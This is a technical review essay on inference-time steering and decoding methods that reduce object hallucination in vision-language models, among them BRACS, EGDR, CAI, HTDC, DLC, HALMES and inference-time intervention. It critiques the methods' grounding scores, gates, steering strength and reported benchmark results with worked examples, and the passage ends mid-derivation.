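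Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found weaker transfer with a stricter test. They swapped naturally occurring activation values along the relevant directions between prompts that gave the passage high and low authority, instead of adding a vector of chosen size. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the change in which source the model followed. A direction learned on the same task closed 57% of the gap, compared with only 9% for one learned on a different task.

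## Setting a grounding threshold and making the smallest correction that meets it

A steering vector that moves a model towards its memory or the passage it was given usually has a fixed length, so it shifts every step by the same amount, even steps that need no correction. Jana and colleagues instead compute the length at every step. Their method for vision-language models, barrier-regulated adaptive closed-form steering (BRACS), uses a single formula to determine what counts as grounded, when to intervene and how strongly. It scores how strongly the model attends to the image and, if the score is below a threshold, shifts the hidden state just far enough to reach it.

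### Attention to the image as a grounding score

BRACS calculates its score separately in each layer that it steers. Let x be the hidden state of the newest token as it enters the layer. The grounding score is the average raw attention score over all H heads and N image tokens:

G(x) = (1 / (H · N)) · Σ_m Σ_j (query_m(x) · key_m(j)) / √d

Here m runs over the heads and j over the image tokens. Raw scores can be negative, and the thresholds in the main experiments are −5 and −6.

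Jana and colleagues checked whether low scores go with hallucination by generating 500 captions with LLaVA-1.5-7B and recording G for about 3,000 words that named objects. They sorted the words by score into nine groups of equal size. In the lowest-scoring group, about 28% of the words named objects that were not in the image, compared with 9–12% in the higher-scoring groups.

A low score is therefore only a weak warning sign. Even in the lowest group, about 72% of the words named real objects. If each of the other eight groups had a hallucination rate of at least 9%, together they contained over 70% of all the hallucinated words. A gate that opened only for the lowest group would therefore miss most of the errors, and most of the words it acted on would already be right.

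### The smallest shift that reaches the threshold

Suppose that G is below the threshold τ. BRACS adds the shortest vector θ for which G(x + θ) ≥ τ. The derivation treats the query as a linear function of x, and the image keys do not change during decoding, so G is linear as well:

G(x + θ) = G(x) + g · θ

The vector g is the gradient of G, the direction in which G rises fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the rise in G per unit of distance in that direction. To reach the threshold, g · θ must be at least τ − G(x). But g · θ can never exceed ‖g‖ · ‖θ‖, and it equals that product only if θ points the same way as g. The shortest sufficient θ therefore points along g and has length (τ − G) / ‖g‖, which gives

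θ* = (τ − G)₊ · g / ‖g‖²

The subscript + turns negative values into zero, so this term acts as the gate. The layer then continues with x + k · θ*, where k is the steering gain. With τ = −5 and ‖g‖ = 0.2, three hidden states would change as follows:

| G before | Gap | Length of θ* | G after, k = 0.5 | G after, k = 1 | G after, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.9 | none | 0 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
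| −5.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −5.1 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| −5.8 | 0.8 | 4 | −5.4 | −5.0 | −4.6 |

Only a gain of k = 1 matches the stated aim. A gain of 0.5 halves the shift and leaves the state below the threshold. A gain of 1.5 overshoots the threshold, so the state that started lowest finishes with the highest score of the three.

In the published formula, g depends only on the query matrices and the image keys, so it stays the same for a given image and layer. BRACS is therefore activation steering with one fixed direction per image and layer, and only the length of the correction varies from token to token. Both tested models also rescale the hidden state before computing the query and rotate the query according to its position. The formula leaves out these two operations, so an actual correction may not land exactly on the threshold.

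The mathematical form comes from earlier work on text. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derived the same correction to keep a language model's hidden states within a permitted range. Instead of attention, LiSeCo (linear semantic control) uses a linear probe in each layer, trained to predict whether a text is toxic, negative in tone or written in English. If w is the probe's weight vector and b is the required limit on its raw output, the correction is

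θ* = (b − w · x) · w / ‖w‖²

whenever the output is on the wrong side of b. The toxicity and sentiment probes each learned from 24,000 labelled texts, so LiSeCo is not training-free. BRACS avoids that training by reading its score from the model's own attention.

LiSeCo's results also show how little such a guarantee covers. According to the probes, the hidden states landed in the chosen range in every test, but the text was less predictable. Tighter limits reduced toxic and negative continuations but never eliminated them. Cheng and Amo Alonso also steered Gemma-2-2B from English to Spanish. A language classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish when the prompts resembled the training data, but only 0.29 when they were computer code. BRACS has the same limitation because its formula controls only the score.

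The correction is the smallest shift in the hidden state at each layer, but Cheng and Amo Alonso point out that solving the problem one layer at a time may not give the smallest total change across layers. A small shift in the hidden state can still change the next-token probabilities a lot.

### Why the edit comes before the projections

BRACS edits the hidden state before the layer computes the query, key and value, so the correction also changes the cached keys and values. Jana and colleagues compared this with an edit to the query alone, using the same threshold, gain and layers. On 500 images, the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) was 47.4% without correction, 45.6% with the query edit and 39.6% with the hidden-state edit.

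They credit the difference to the consistent cache. But the hidden-state edit also passes directly into all later layers through the running sum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cache's effect. The current token's attention to the image seems to be a small part of the explanation, because the query edit is meant to reach the same threshold but achieved only 1.8 of the 7.8 points.

### Captions improve, and greedy decoding is the fair baseline

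Jana and colleagues tested BRACS on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, both released in 2023. The table shows the results for 500 captions, in percentages, before and after the correction.

| Model and decoding | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, greedy | 47.8 → 40.0 | 13.0 → 10.9 | 78.9 → 77.3 |
| LLaVA, nucleus | 56.6 → 47.2 | 17.8 → 13.6 | 73.1 → 74.9 |
| LLaVA, beam | 50.8 → 44.8 | 15.0 → 13.5 | 77.4 → 76.7 |
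| Qwen, greedy | 46.6 → 40.8 | 12.5 → 11.2 | 75.6 → 77.4 |
| Qwen, nucleus | 49.4 → 42.2 | 13.1 → 11.0 | 73.6 → 72.1 |
| Qwen, beam | 45.5 → 38.0 | 13.0 → 10.5 | 76.6 → 75.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.4 points is for LLaVA with nucleus sampling. With BRACS, sampling scores 47.2% (lower is better), but greedy decoding without any correction scores 47.8% and mentions more of the real objects. Turning sampling off could therefore give nearly all of the same reduction in invented objects.

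The gain over greedy decoding, 7.8 points or 39 fewer captions with an invented object out of 500, is better evidence for the method. The experiment on the query edit found the same difference on a separate sample of images, and recall fell by only 1.6 points. Two competing methods did less well on LLaVA. PAI, which amplifies attention to the image, scored 44.3%, and SPIN, which suppresses heads that attend little to the image, scored 43.2%. Both had lower recall than BRACS.

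In the paper's own results for Qwen with greedy decoding, SPIN lowered CHAIR_s to 31.0%, almost ten points below BRACS, though SPIN's recall was also five points lower. This is an exception to the paper's claim that BRACS leads on every hallucination benchmark.

### More "yes" answers on POPE

On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, BRACS raised LLaVA's overall accuracy from 85.1% to 86.6% and its F1 from 83.6 to 86.4. The gain was smallest on the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear with those in the image. Accuracy there rose from 83.57% to 83.67%, or three more correct answers in 3,000. Jana and colleagues selected the method's settings on these questions, which may explain part of even that small difference.

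Accuracy and F1 together reveal how the answers changed. If half of the 3,000 questions in each set concern objects that are present, the two scores determine the number of correct and false "yes" answers:

| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | F1 | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Greedy | 85.50 | 83.84 | 1,128 | 63 |
| Popular | BRACS | 87.10 | 86.91 | 1,285 | 172 |
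| Adversarial | Greedy | 83.57 | 82.07 | 1,128 | 121 |
| Adversarial | BRACS | 83.67 | 83.03 | 1,199 | 189 |

BRACS made the model answer "yes" more often, both for objects that were there and for objects that weren't. False "yes" answers, the kind of error BRACS is meant to reduce, nearly tripled on the popular questions. F1 still rose because the uncorrected model answered "yes" too rarely, as in the earlier tests of visual contrastive decoding.

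The calculation also reveals an inconsistency in the BRACS scores. The POPE sets contain the same questions about present objects and differ only in those about absent ones, so plain greedy decoding produces 1,128 correct "yes" answers on both. With one fixed configuration and greedy decoding, BRACS should also produce the same number on both, but its scores imply 1,285 and 1,199. At least one of the two rows probably comes from a different setting or contains an error.

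BRACS had mixed results on general benchmarks. It raised LLaVA's score on MME, a set of yes/no questions about perception and reasoning, from 1,866 to 1,880, and barely changed its score on the multiple-choice MMBench. On LLaVA-Bench, which asks for longer written answers, it lowered the score from 58.2 to 54.8 for LLaVA and from 65.5 to 62.8 for Qwen. The abstract's claim that BRACS matches or improves all four general benchmarks is therefore wrong for LLaVA-Bench, the one that depends most on free text. However, LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so its scores are noisy. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about hallucination scored from 0 to 6, BRACS raised the score by 0.15 points for LLaVA and 0.08 for Qwen.

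### How selective the gate is

BRACS is meant to leave well-grounded steps alone, but on 500 adversarial questions its gate was open in an average of 13.5 of the 16 steered layers, or about 84%. This makes it close to an always-on method whose strength varies.

The threshold that Jana and colleagues chose also sits on a narrow peak. The table shows how many points LLaVA's adversarial scores gained or lost against uncorrected greedy decoding, with k = 1 and steering in layers 12 to 27:

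| Threshold τ | Change in accuracy | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| −5 | +0.10 | +0.96 |
| −4 | −2.34 | +0.19 |
| −3 | −3.77 | −0.67 |

Only one of the four thresholds improved accuracy. At −6, where the gate opens least often and the corrections are smallest, the model did worse than with no correction. At −4, it lost more than two points of accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the gain and the starting layer. At τ = −5, gains of 0.3 and 0.5 stayed within 0.1 points of the best accuracy, while a gain of 1.5 lowered it to 82.4%. Starting at layer 16 instead of 12 gave 82.9%, below greedy decoding, and starting at the bottom of the network lowered accuracy to 64.9%. Qwen needed a different threshold and different layers, but it was much less sensitive to these choices. Its chosen settings raised adversarial accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%, and every setting tested kept accuracy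 above the uncorrected score.

None of these tests separates timing from strength, because raising τ opens the gate more often and lengthens every correction. Jana and colleagues illustrate the harm of always-on steering with one caption of a yellow bus, in which continuous correction added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light. They describe that variant as the limit of a very high threshold, which would make the corrections very large as well as continuous. They also found 28 POPE questions on which BRACS kept a correct "yes" that at least one competing method changed to "no", but a search for that pattern can only find cases that favour BRACS. A fairer test would apply corrections of the same average length with and without the gate.

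### Whether a higher score gives the image more attention

Raising G does not necessarily make the model attend more to the image. The softmax that converts raw scores into attention weights depends only on the differences between scores. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The image's share of attention rises only if its scores rise relative to those of the text.

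Suppose four image tokens have raw scores of −5.8 and four text tokens have raw scores of −4.8. The image then receives 27% of the attention. If the correction raises the image scores by 0.8 and leaves the text scores unchanged, the image's share rises to 45%. If it raises all eight scores by 0.8, the share stays at 27%. If it raises the image scores by 0.8 and the text scores by 1.0, the share falls to 23%. G reaches the threshold of −5 in all three cases.

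BRACS shifts the query towards the average image key, so its effect depends on how image keys differ from text keys. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for speeding up attention, relies on the observation that each token's key is a large component shared by all tokens plus a small component of its own. Shifting the query along the shared component raises every score equally, so it doesn't change attention.

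However, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *MaLoRA* that image and text keys form separate groups. In one early layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a statistical distance between the two groups was about 0.94, compared with 0.01 between two samples of image keys and 0.02 between two samples of text keys. The average image key must therefore contain something that text keys lack, and shifting towards it could raise the image's scores by more.

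Both findings can be true. The image would then gain some attention, but less than the rise in G suggests. To settle the question, someone would have to measure the image's share of attention after the softmax, with and without the correction, in the layers that BRACS steers. A score that subtracts the average raw score of the text tokens from that of the image tokens could also avoid the problem, because any shared component would cancel. This score would still be linear in the hidden state, so the same formula for the smallest correction would apply.

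### Attention to the right part of the image

A word's position in the caption may also confound the evidence for G as a warning sign. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) examined captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 images. Attention to the image declines as a caption grows, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late, so real objects received more attention overall. But at most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real objects at the same position.

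A made-up example shows how this reversal can occur. Suppose real objects receive an attention weight of 0.30 early in a caption and 0.20 late in it, while invented ones receive 0.32 early and 0.22 late. If 80% of the real objects but only 20% of the invented ones appear early, the averages are 0.28 for real objects and 0.24 for invented ones. The invented objects have the lower average even though they receive more attention at both positions.

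Zohrabi and colleagues used attention weights after the softmax, whereas BRACS uses raw scores, so their result doesn't directly refute the finding of 28% against 9–12%. But that comparison pooled words from all positions. If G also falls as a caption grows, some of its predictive power may come from how late a word appears, which could be measured by simply counting tokens. Averaging over all heads also discards information. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector on the attention of individual heads and layers, and it was less effective at reducing hallucination without those detailed measurements.

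Two other experiments found little difference in total attention. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared real and invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 images. Both kinds received similar attention in layers 20 to 27, all of which BRACS steers. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant drop in attention to the image for hallucinated outputs. When they used PAI to increase that attention across the model, some heads still focused on the system instructions at decisive steps.

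To see what the attended regions contained, Wang and colleagues then applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states of the most-attended image tokens, which shows the words those states would predict. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the attended region produced word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it was attending to a blurry patch on the ground that did not produce the word.

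Masking the attended region and regenerating the caption removed the invented object in about two thirds of cases, so the region had misled the model. In the remaining third, the object stayed in the caption and attention moved elsewhere, as when a model adds a microwave to the caption of a kitchen photo because kitchens usually have one. Increasing attention to the whole image could make the first kind of error worse, because it may strengthen the misleading region's influence. *SAVAA* (2026) therefore distinguishes hallucinations introduced by a uniform boost to image attention from those that remain but would disappear with a stronger boost.

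Even attention to the correct region doesn't ensure a correct answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the evidence for each question. The deeper layers of several models attended more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "4", the number in the real logo. For such an error, an attention-based score would indicate good grounding, and the gate would probably stay closed.

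Jana and colleagues acknowledge that G ignores where in the image the model attends. In one of their examples, BRACS correctly named a mouse and a keyboard but placed the mouse on the wrong side. A score could account for how attention is distributed, since *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is concentrated for faithful words and diffuse for hallucinated ones. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the share of image attention that falls on the object itself. Calculating it requires an outline of the object, which is available for annotated test images but not for new ones.

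## Deciding at which steps to intervene

BRACS's gate was open in about 84% of the layers it steers. Other methods try to intervene less often, because correcting a step that was already sound can introduce an error, and every later token then builds on the changed text.

### Missed errors and needless interventions

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, applied five contrastive decoding methods at every step while Qwen3-VL-8B generated captions. With nucleus sampling and no correction, CHAIR_s was 33.6%. Four of the five methods made it worse, by up to 5.2 points. Liu (2026), in *HTDC*, gives an example of how this can happen. When asked what a factory in a photograph makes, LLaVA-1.5 identified it as a Leica factory. With visual contrastive decoding (VCD) at every step, it instead wrote "X factory" and went on to describe the city.

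A gate can fail by staying closed at a step that introduces an error or by opening at a sound step. If the gate uses a risk score, lowering the threshold τ reduces missed errors but adds needless interventions. If it uses a grounding score, raising τ has the same effect. Because errors are rare, even an accurate gate intervenes mostly at sound steps.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 steps would introduce an error and that a correction repairs half of the errors it reaches. With a low τ the gate opens at 80% of the errors and 10% of the sound steps. With a high τ it opens at 50% and 2%. The last two columns show errors repaired minus errors introduced, for two assumptions about how often a correction spoils a sound step:

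| Gate | Errors reached | Sound steps corrected | Net repairs, 1% spoiled | Net repairs, 10% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 20 | 980 | +0.2 | −88 |
| Low τ | 16 | 98 | +7.0 | −1.8 |
| High τ | 10 | 20 | +4.8 | +3.0 |

The low threshold is better if corrections are mostly harmless, and the high one is better if they often do damage. The best τ therefore depends on the strength of the correction as well as the accuracy of the signal.

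### Lowering the threshold after an uncertain step

Entropy-gated dynamic rectification (EGDR), the method of Alvi and colleagues, changes τ from step to step. To find its steering vector, the researchers take questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers correctly and replay the same answers with the image masked. The average difference between the hidden states with and without the mask gives a visual direction. A second direction separates wrong answers from right ones when the image is masked, and so reflects the model's language habits. The researchers remove the visual direction's component along this second direction and rescale the result, v, to length 1.

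The risk of a hidden state h is its negative alignment with v:

R(h) = −cos(h, v)

If R is above τ, the software adds k · v to the hidden state at layer 30, the second-to-last layer, where the gain k is 1.1. The fixed gate sets τ at the 80th percentile of the risk on correct answers, so it should open at about one in five correct steps. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives τ = −0.094. The negative value means most correct states point slightly towards v, although the paper describes them as pointing slightly away.

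EGDR lowers this threshold if the previous step's prediction had high entropy. It divides the entropy by its maximum, so that H lies between 0 and 1, and compares it with the range from 0.008 to 0.059, which covers the middle 80% of the steps that settle an answer in the calibration data:

e_t = (H_(t−1) − 0.008) / (0.059 − 0.008), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

τ_t = τ − 0.5 · e_t · |τ|

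For a hidden state with a risk of −0.12, the gate would respond as follows:

| Entropy at the previous step | e_t | Threshold τ_t | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | −0.094 | closed |
| 0.030 | 0.43 | −0.114 | closed |
| 0.200 | 1 | −0.141 | open |

The absolute value in the formula is essential because a simpler rule, τ · (1 − 0.5 · e_t), lowers a positive threshold but raises a negative one. Here, full uncertainty would move τ from −0.094 to −0.047, so a state with a risk of −0.07, which the fixed gate corrects, would go uncorrected.

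In long captions, 71.6% of steps have an entropy above 0.059, so EGDR mostly switches between two thresholds, −0.094 and −0.141. It also opens the gate far more often than the fixed threshold does. To separate timing from frequency, Alvi and colleagues added a control with a lower fixed threshold and nearly the same firing rate:

| Gate | Firing rate | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0 | 15.3 |
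| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Fixed threshold, matched firing rate | 58.2% | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| EGDR | 58.0% | 29.0 | 13.6 |

The fixed gate accounts for 21 of the 24 points by which CHAIR_s fell. Intervening more often lowers it by another 1.5 points, and entropy-based timing by a further 1.5, or about 6% of the total. Timing accounts for a larger share of the improvement in CHAIR_i, 0.4 of 1.7 points. The scores are averages over ten samples of 500 images, so 1.5 points is seven or eight captions per sample, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Entropy-based timing can also reduce the number of interventions. With half the adjustment to τ, EGDR intervened at 38.1% of steps and scored 30.5, the same score as the fixed gate, which intervened at 58.2% of steps.

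The large fall in CHAIR_s should be interpreted with some caution because CHAIR_i fell much less. If every mention had the same independent chance of being false, the scores would imply about 4.5 objects per caption without steering and 2.3 with EGDR. But average length fell only from 96 to 88 words. Either the captions name far fewer objects or the errors cluster in fewer captions, and we can't tell which without recall. Alvi and colleagues leave measures of coverage to future work.

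EGDR adjusts its threshold using the entropy of the previous prediction. It cannot use the current step's final entropy, because the software would have to finish the last layer and then go back to edit layer 30. The first token has no previous prediction, so EGDR sets e_1 to zero and the fixed threshold applies. On POPE, where the first token usually settles the answer, EGDR's F1 scores were within 0.02 points of the fixed gate's. In captions, its advantage in CHAIR_s grew from 0.5 points with a limit of 64 tokens to 3.0 points with a limit of 512. Using the previous step's entropy also means that EGDR responds to uncertainty about the word just written, which may be "a", when the risk lies in the noun that follows.

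### Reading uncertainty inside the layers

A gate can avoid this delay by using predictions from intermediate layers of the current step. In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply the output matrix to the hidden state at each deep layer and compute the entropy of the resulting prediction. If the entropy exceeds τ, their method, context-aware attention intervention (CAI), increases the next layer's attention to the image. Because CAI doesn't need a prediction from an earlier step, it also works on the first token.

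CAI also chooses where to look. It compares the newest token with each image patch at the bottom layer and changes the raw attention scores by

new score = score + |score| · σ(cosine similarity)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so σ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the least relevant patch therefore gets more than a third of the proportional boost given to the most relevant one.

On LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 128 tokens, CAI lowered CHAIR_s from 56.6 to 43.6 and added 3% to the time per token. PAI, which boosts attention to the whole image at every step, lowered it only to 54.8. CAI and PAI differ in both when and where they intervene, so comparing them doesn't isolate the gate's effect. In a sweep on yes/no questions, a threshold of 0.1 did better than 0.05 or 0.15. Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that small corrections help at uncertain tokens, but they assume the correction already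 moves the prediction in a helpful direction. If it does, a small enough correction would help at confident tokens too.

HTDC, or hesitation-triggered differential calibration, looks for fluctuation across layers instead. DoLa and SAKED interpret late changes in opposite ways, but Liu separates steady change from wavering. At each sampled late layer, the software computes how the probabilities of the leading tokens have changed since the previous sampled layer, and compares that change with a moving average of recent changes:

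r = 1 − cos(latest change, average change)

The value of r is close to 0 when a word's probability climbs steadily and can approach 2 when the prediction reverses direction. The hesitation score combines the average r with the share of layers where r is unusually high.

Above the threshold, HTDC runs the network twice more, once with a degraded image and once with the content of the question removed, and contrasts both runs with the ordinary prediction. It did this at 5.3% of steps on MME's yes/no questions. Each token took 71 milliseconds, compared with 61 for ordinary decoding and 169 for VCD.

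On LLaVA-1.5 captions, HTDC lowered CHAIR_s from 18.2 to 11.6, while recall fell from 61.9% to 58.2%. The gain doesn't seem to come from comparing images, since CHAIR_s stayed at 11.6 without the degraded-image run but returned to 18.2 without the run that removes the question. Liu nevertheless calls the image comparison indispensable for captions. The gate was a compromise between reducing hallucinations and preserving recall. Correcting every step gave the fewest hallucinations but a recall of 57.2%, compared with 59.2% with the gate in the same test.

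Liu also reports that VCD cut recall to 26.5%. But VCD barely changed caption length in Alvi and colleagues' experiments, so the drop Liu found may be due more to the implementation than to correcting every step.

Pairing low-compute monitoring with higher-compute correction can also work for text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for medical answers that monitors the model's internal state at every token. After a warning, a contrastive method re-ranks the candidate tokens for a limited number of steps, and then ordinary decoding resumes.

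### Checking candidates with an outside model

All these signals come from the network that makes the errors. Dynamic logits calibration (DLC), from Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Semantic Drift*, brings in CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP first scores the last few words of the caption, and a running average of these scores gives a baseline B. For each leading candidate c, DLC then averages two more scores, one for the recent words followed by c and one for c alone. Calling this average S(c), the update is

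A(c) = (S(c) − B) / (1 − B)

new z_c = z_c · exp(a · (1 − B)² · σ(A(c)))

where a sets the maximum strength. A candidate that matches the image better than the recent text did has a positive A and receives a larger multiplier. The correction also grows as B falls, which is how DLC responds to a caption that drifts away from its image.

Strictly speaking, DLC has no gate, because the strength reaches zero only if B reaches 1. A fall in B from 0.30 to 0.20 would raise the factor (1 − B)² only modestly, from 0.49 to 0.64. The multiplier is also above 1 for every candidate. If a · (1 − B)² were 1 and every A were zero, all the leading logits would grow by 65%, which would change their relative probabilities as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.61. If a logit is negative, a larger multiplier makes the token less likely, which is the kind of sign problem that EGDR avoids.

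With a limit of 512 tokens, DLC lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 52.3 to 38.4. The baseline sampled from the full distribution, so part of the gain may come from less random sampling. CHAIR_s fell from 41.2 with 10 candidates to 35.8 with 50, then rose to 39.8 with 200, an increase Chen and colleagues attribute to noise from improbable tokens. With 50 candidates, a caption took 5.35 seconds instead of 3.64.

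CLIP's score is useful as an outside check mainly because it does not depend on the language model's confidence. But it is not fully independent, because LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder to process the image. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a different image–text model, gave a CHAIR_s of 39.4, compared with 36.6 for CLIP in the same test.

### Attention patterns before a noun

HALMES tries to predict when the model is about to name an object that isn't in the image. It records how much each attention head attends to the image, as well as attention to the prompt and the caption so far, the balance between text and image, and how widely attention spreads. A small network learns from captions of 5,000 images which patterns precede an invented object. HALMES therefore requires training, but it is a useful comparison because it directly tests the timing of interventions.

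Before the model named an invented object, its attention was more diffuse, and it favoured the image less in the early layers but more in the middle and deep ones. Under BRACS, which steers LLaVA's middle and deep layers, this pattern would count as good grounding. A noun's position in the caption may explain some of the differences. Hu and colleagues discarded correct nouns that came after the first invented one, so the correct examples tend to come earlier in the captions, and the network could learn to rely partly on how much text precedes a noun.

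On held-out examples from Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector flagged 86.4% of the segments that came just before invented objects and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the others. When Hu and colleagues applied a detector trained on one model to another, the false alarm rate rose to about 34%, so each model needs its own detector.

In use, HALMES opens the gate once the risk stays above one threshold for several steps and closes it once the risk stays below a second, lower one. This prevents rapid switching. The gate was open at about 70% of steps, although only about one object mention in seven was invented without correction, so many of its interventions must have been needless. The table compares it with other ways of choosing the steps, on 100 images and averaged over the five contrastive methods:

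| Where the contrast applies | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.0 | 14.5 | 38.8 |
| Every step | 36.4 | 13.1 | 40.7 |
| Random 70% of steps | 36.9 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| 70% of steps, in regular blocks | 36.5 | 14.7 | 41.0 |
| HALMES gate, about 70% | 32.4 | 12.3 | 44.8 |

Timing accounted for nearly all of the improvement in CHAIR_s with the contrastive methods, but only 6% with EGDR. The EGDR vector helped even with a simple fixed threshold, whereas the contrastive methods had almost no effect on average until HALMES selected the steps.

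The benefit was less consistent on AMBER, another test of image descriptions. With VCD, the gate lowered the share of InternVL3.5-8B's descriptions containing a hallucination from 38.7% to 28.0%, but left Qwen3-VL-8B's at 37.3%. The results are also sensitive to the thresholds. On a small calibration set, raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% increased the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 31% to 49%. Making the gap between the two thresholds slightly narrower or wider raised it to 45% or 46%, so the chosen setting may have done well partly by chance.

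### What steering at random steps achieves

A gate's signal is useful only if it selects tokens better than chance does. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) apply a steering vector at each token with probability p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering every token. Steering 70% of the tokens towards fear or sadness gave over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma-2-2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text looks to another model) rose with the share of steered tokens. The best gain was higher when fewer tokens received the vector.

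These experiments did not test hallucination, and the result may not carry over. Toxicity and emotion run through a whole passage, so intervening at one word can affect the tone of the next. An invented object, such as a bench, depends on one or two particular tokens, which randomly chosen steps may miss. Random timing did not help in the HALMES experiments, but even contrast at every step had hardly any effect there, so there was little for random timing to preserve.

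Eshraghi and colleagues propose random selection as a control for any selective method. This would be informative for EGDR, whose matched control still uses the risk score to choose steps. Steering a random 21% of steps would show how much of the 21-point fall with the fixed gate depends on that score and how much comes from adding the vector at any step.

### Confident hallucinations

An uncertainty gate can't catch confident errors. In one caption from Lei and colleagues, the model invents a plane, but the entropy stays below the threshold in layer after layer, so CAI never intervenes. Such cases may be common, because invented objects tended to have lower entropy than other words in Zhao and colleagues' small sample of captions.

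The same problem occurs in text, even when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) defines these cases by three conditions: the model has this knowledge, it gives a wrong answer to a naturally worded prompt, and its certainty in that answer exceeds a set threshold. Scoring only these cases exposes a weakness that overall averages can hide. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), every certainty measure tested missed a substantial share of hallucinations in every model. Agreement between repeated samples missed the most, while token probability and entropy missed fewer.

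The gates fail to different degrees when the model is confident in a wrong word. HTDC would probably stay inactive, because a prediction that moves steadily towards the wrong word produces no hesitation. EGDR returns to its fixed threshold, which can still open the gate if the hidden state points away from the visual direction. DLC can lower the wrong word relative to the other candidates, provided that CLIP detects the mismatch and one of those candidates is better. Huang describes using uncertainty to trigger a search or a return to an earlier word, but a confident error would trigger neither.

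Changing τ helps little. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* notes that a stricter certainty requirement catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct, low-certainty answers. Alvi and colleagues' measurements suggest that this problem could be severe in captions. Because 71.6% of steps had an entropy above 0.059, a gate based on entropy alone would have to open at more than seven steps in ten to catch an invented object with an entropy of 0.05.

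## How strength affects truthfulness and other abilities

In activation steering, the steering gain k sets how far the method shifts the model's activations once a gate triggers the intervention. Raising k affects the model's other abilities as well as its truthfulness.

### A fixed gain along a truthful direction

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is an early example. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and recorded the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B at the last token of each pair. For each head they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. ITI edits only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the chosen configuration:

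new output = output + k · σ · u

The direction u points from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along u, so k is the size of the shift in standard deviations. ITI adds the same shift at every token of the answer, without a gate.

At k = 20, the joint TruthfulQA score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, and the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 45.1%. The joint score is the product of the true and informative shares, so the informative share fell only from about 97% to 94%. Extra refusals can therefore explain at most about 3 of the 13.5 points gained in truthfulness.

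Steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the model gave that token about 22% less probability on (geometric) average. A random direction at the same gain barely changed the joint score (31.2%) or cross-entropy (2.19), so the size of the shift alone does not explain the damage. The probe's own weight vector, at its best gain, raised the joint score to only 34.8%. A direction that is good for detecting truth is not necessarily good for steering towards it, and Huang likewise treats a successful probe as only a candidate location for an intervention.

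As Li and colleagues increased the gain, the joint score rose and then fell, and the model replied "I have no comment" more often. The trade-off was larger on Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA. ITI raised Vicuna's share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the joint scores imply that informative answers fell from 93% to 84%, and cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36. On LLaMA-7B, when 5% of the questions were available as examples, the simpler method of putting them in the prompt gave a joint score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for ITI.

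### What theory predicts as the gain grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of these curves for an idealised model. They assume that the vocabulary splits into separate groups, one per concept, and that each context contains words from only one group. A word is more likely after a context from its own group. The model computes logits from the hidden state with a single matrix and has learned the training probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the average hidden state over contexts with the target concept minus the average over contexts without it.

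In such a model the logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, so adding k times the vector gives

p_k(v) ∝ p(v) · e^(k · M(v))

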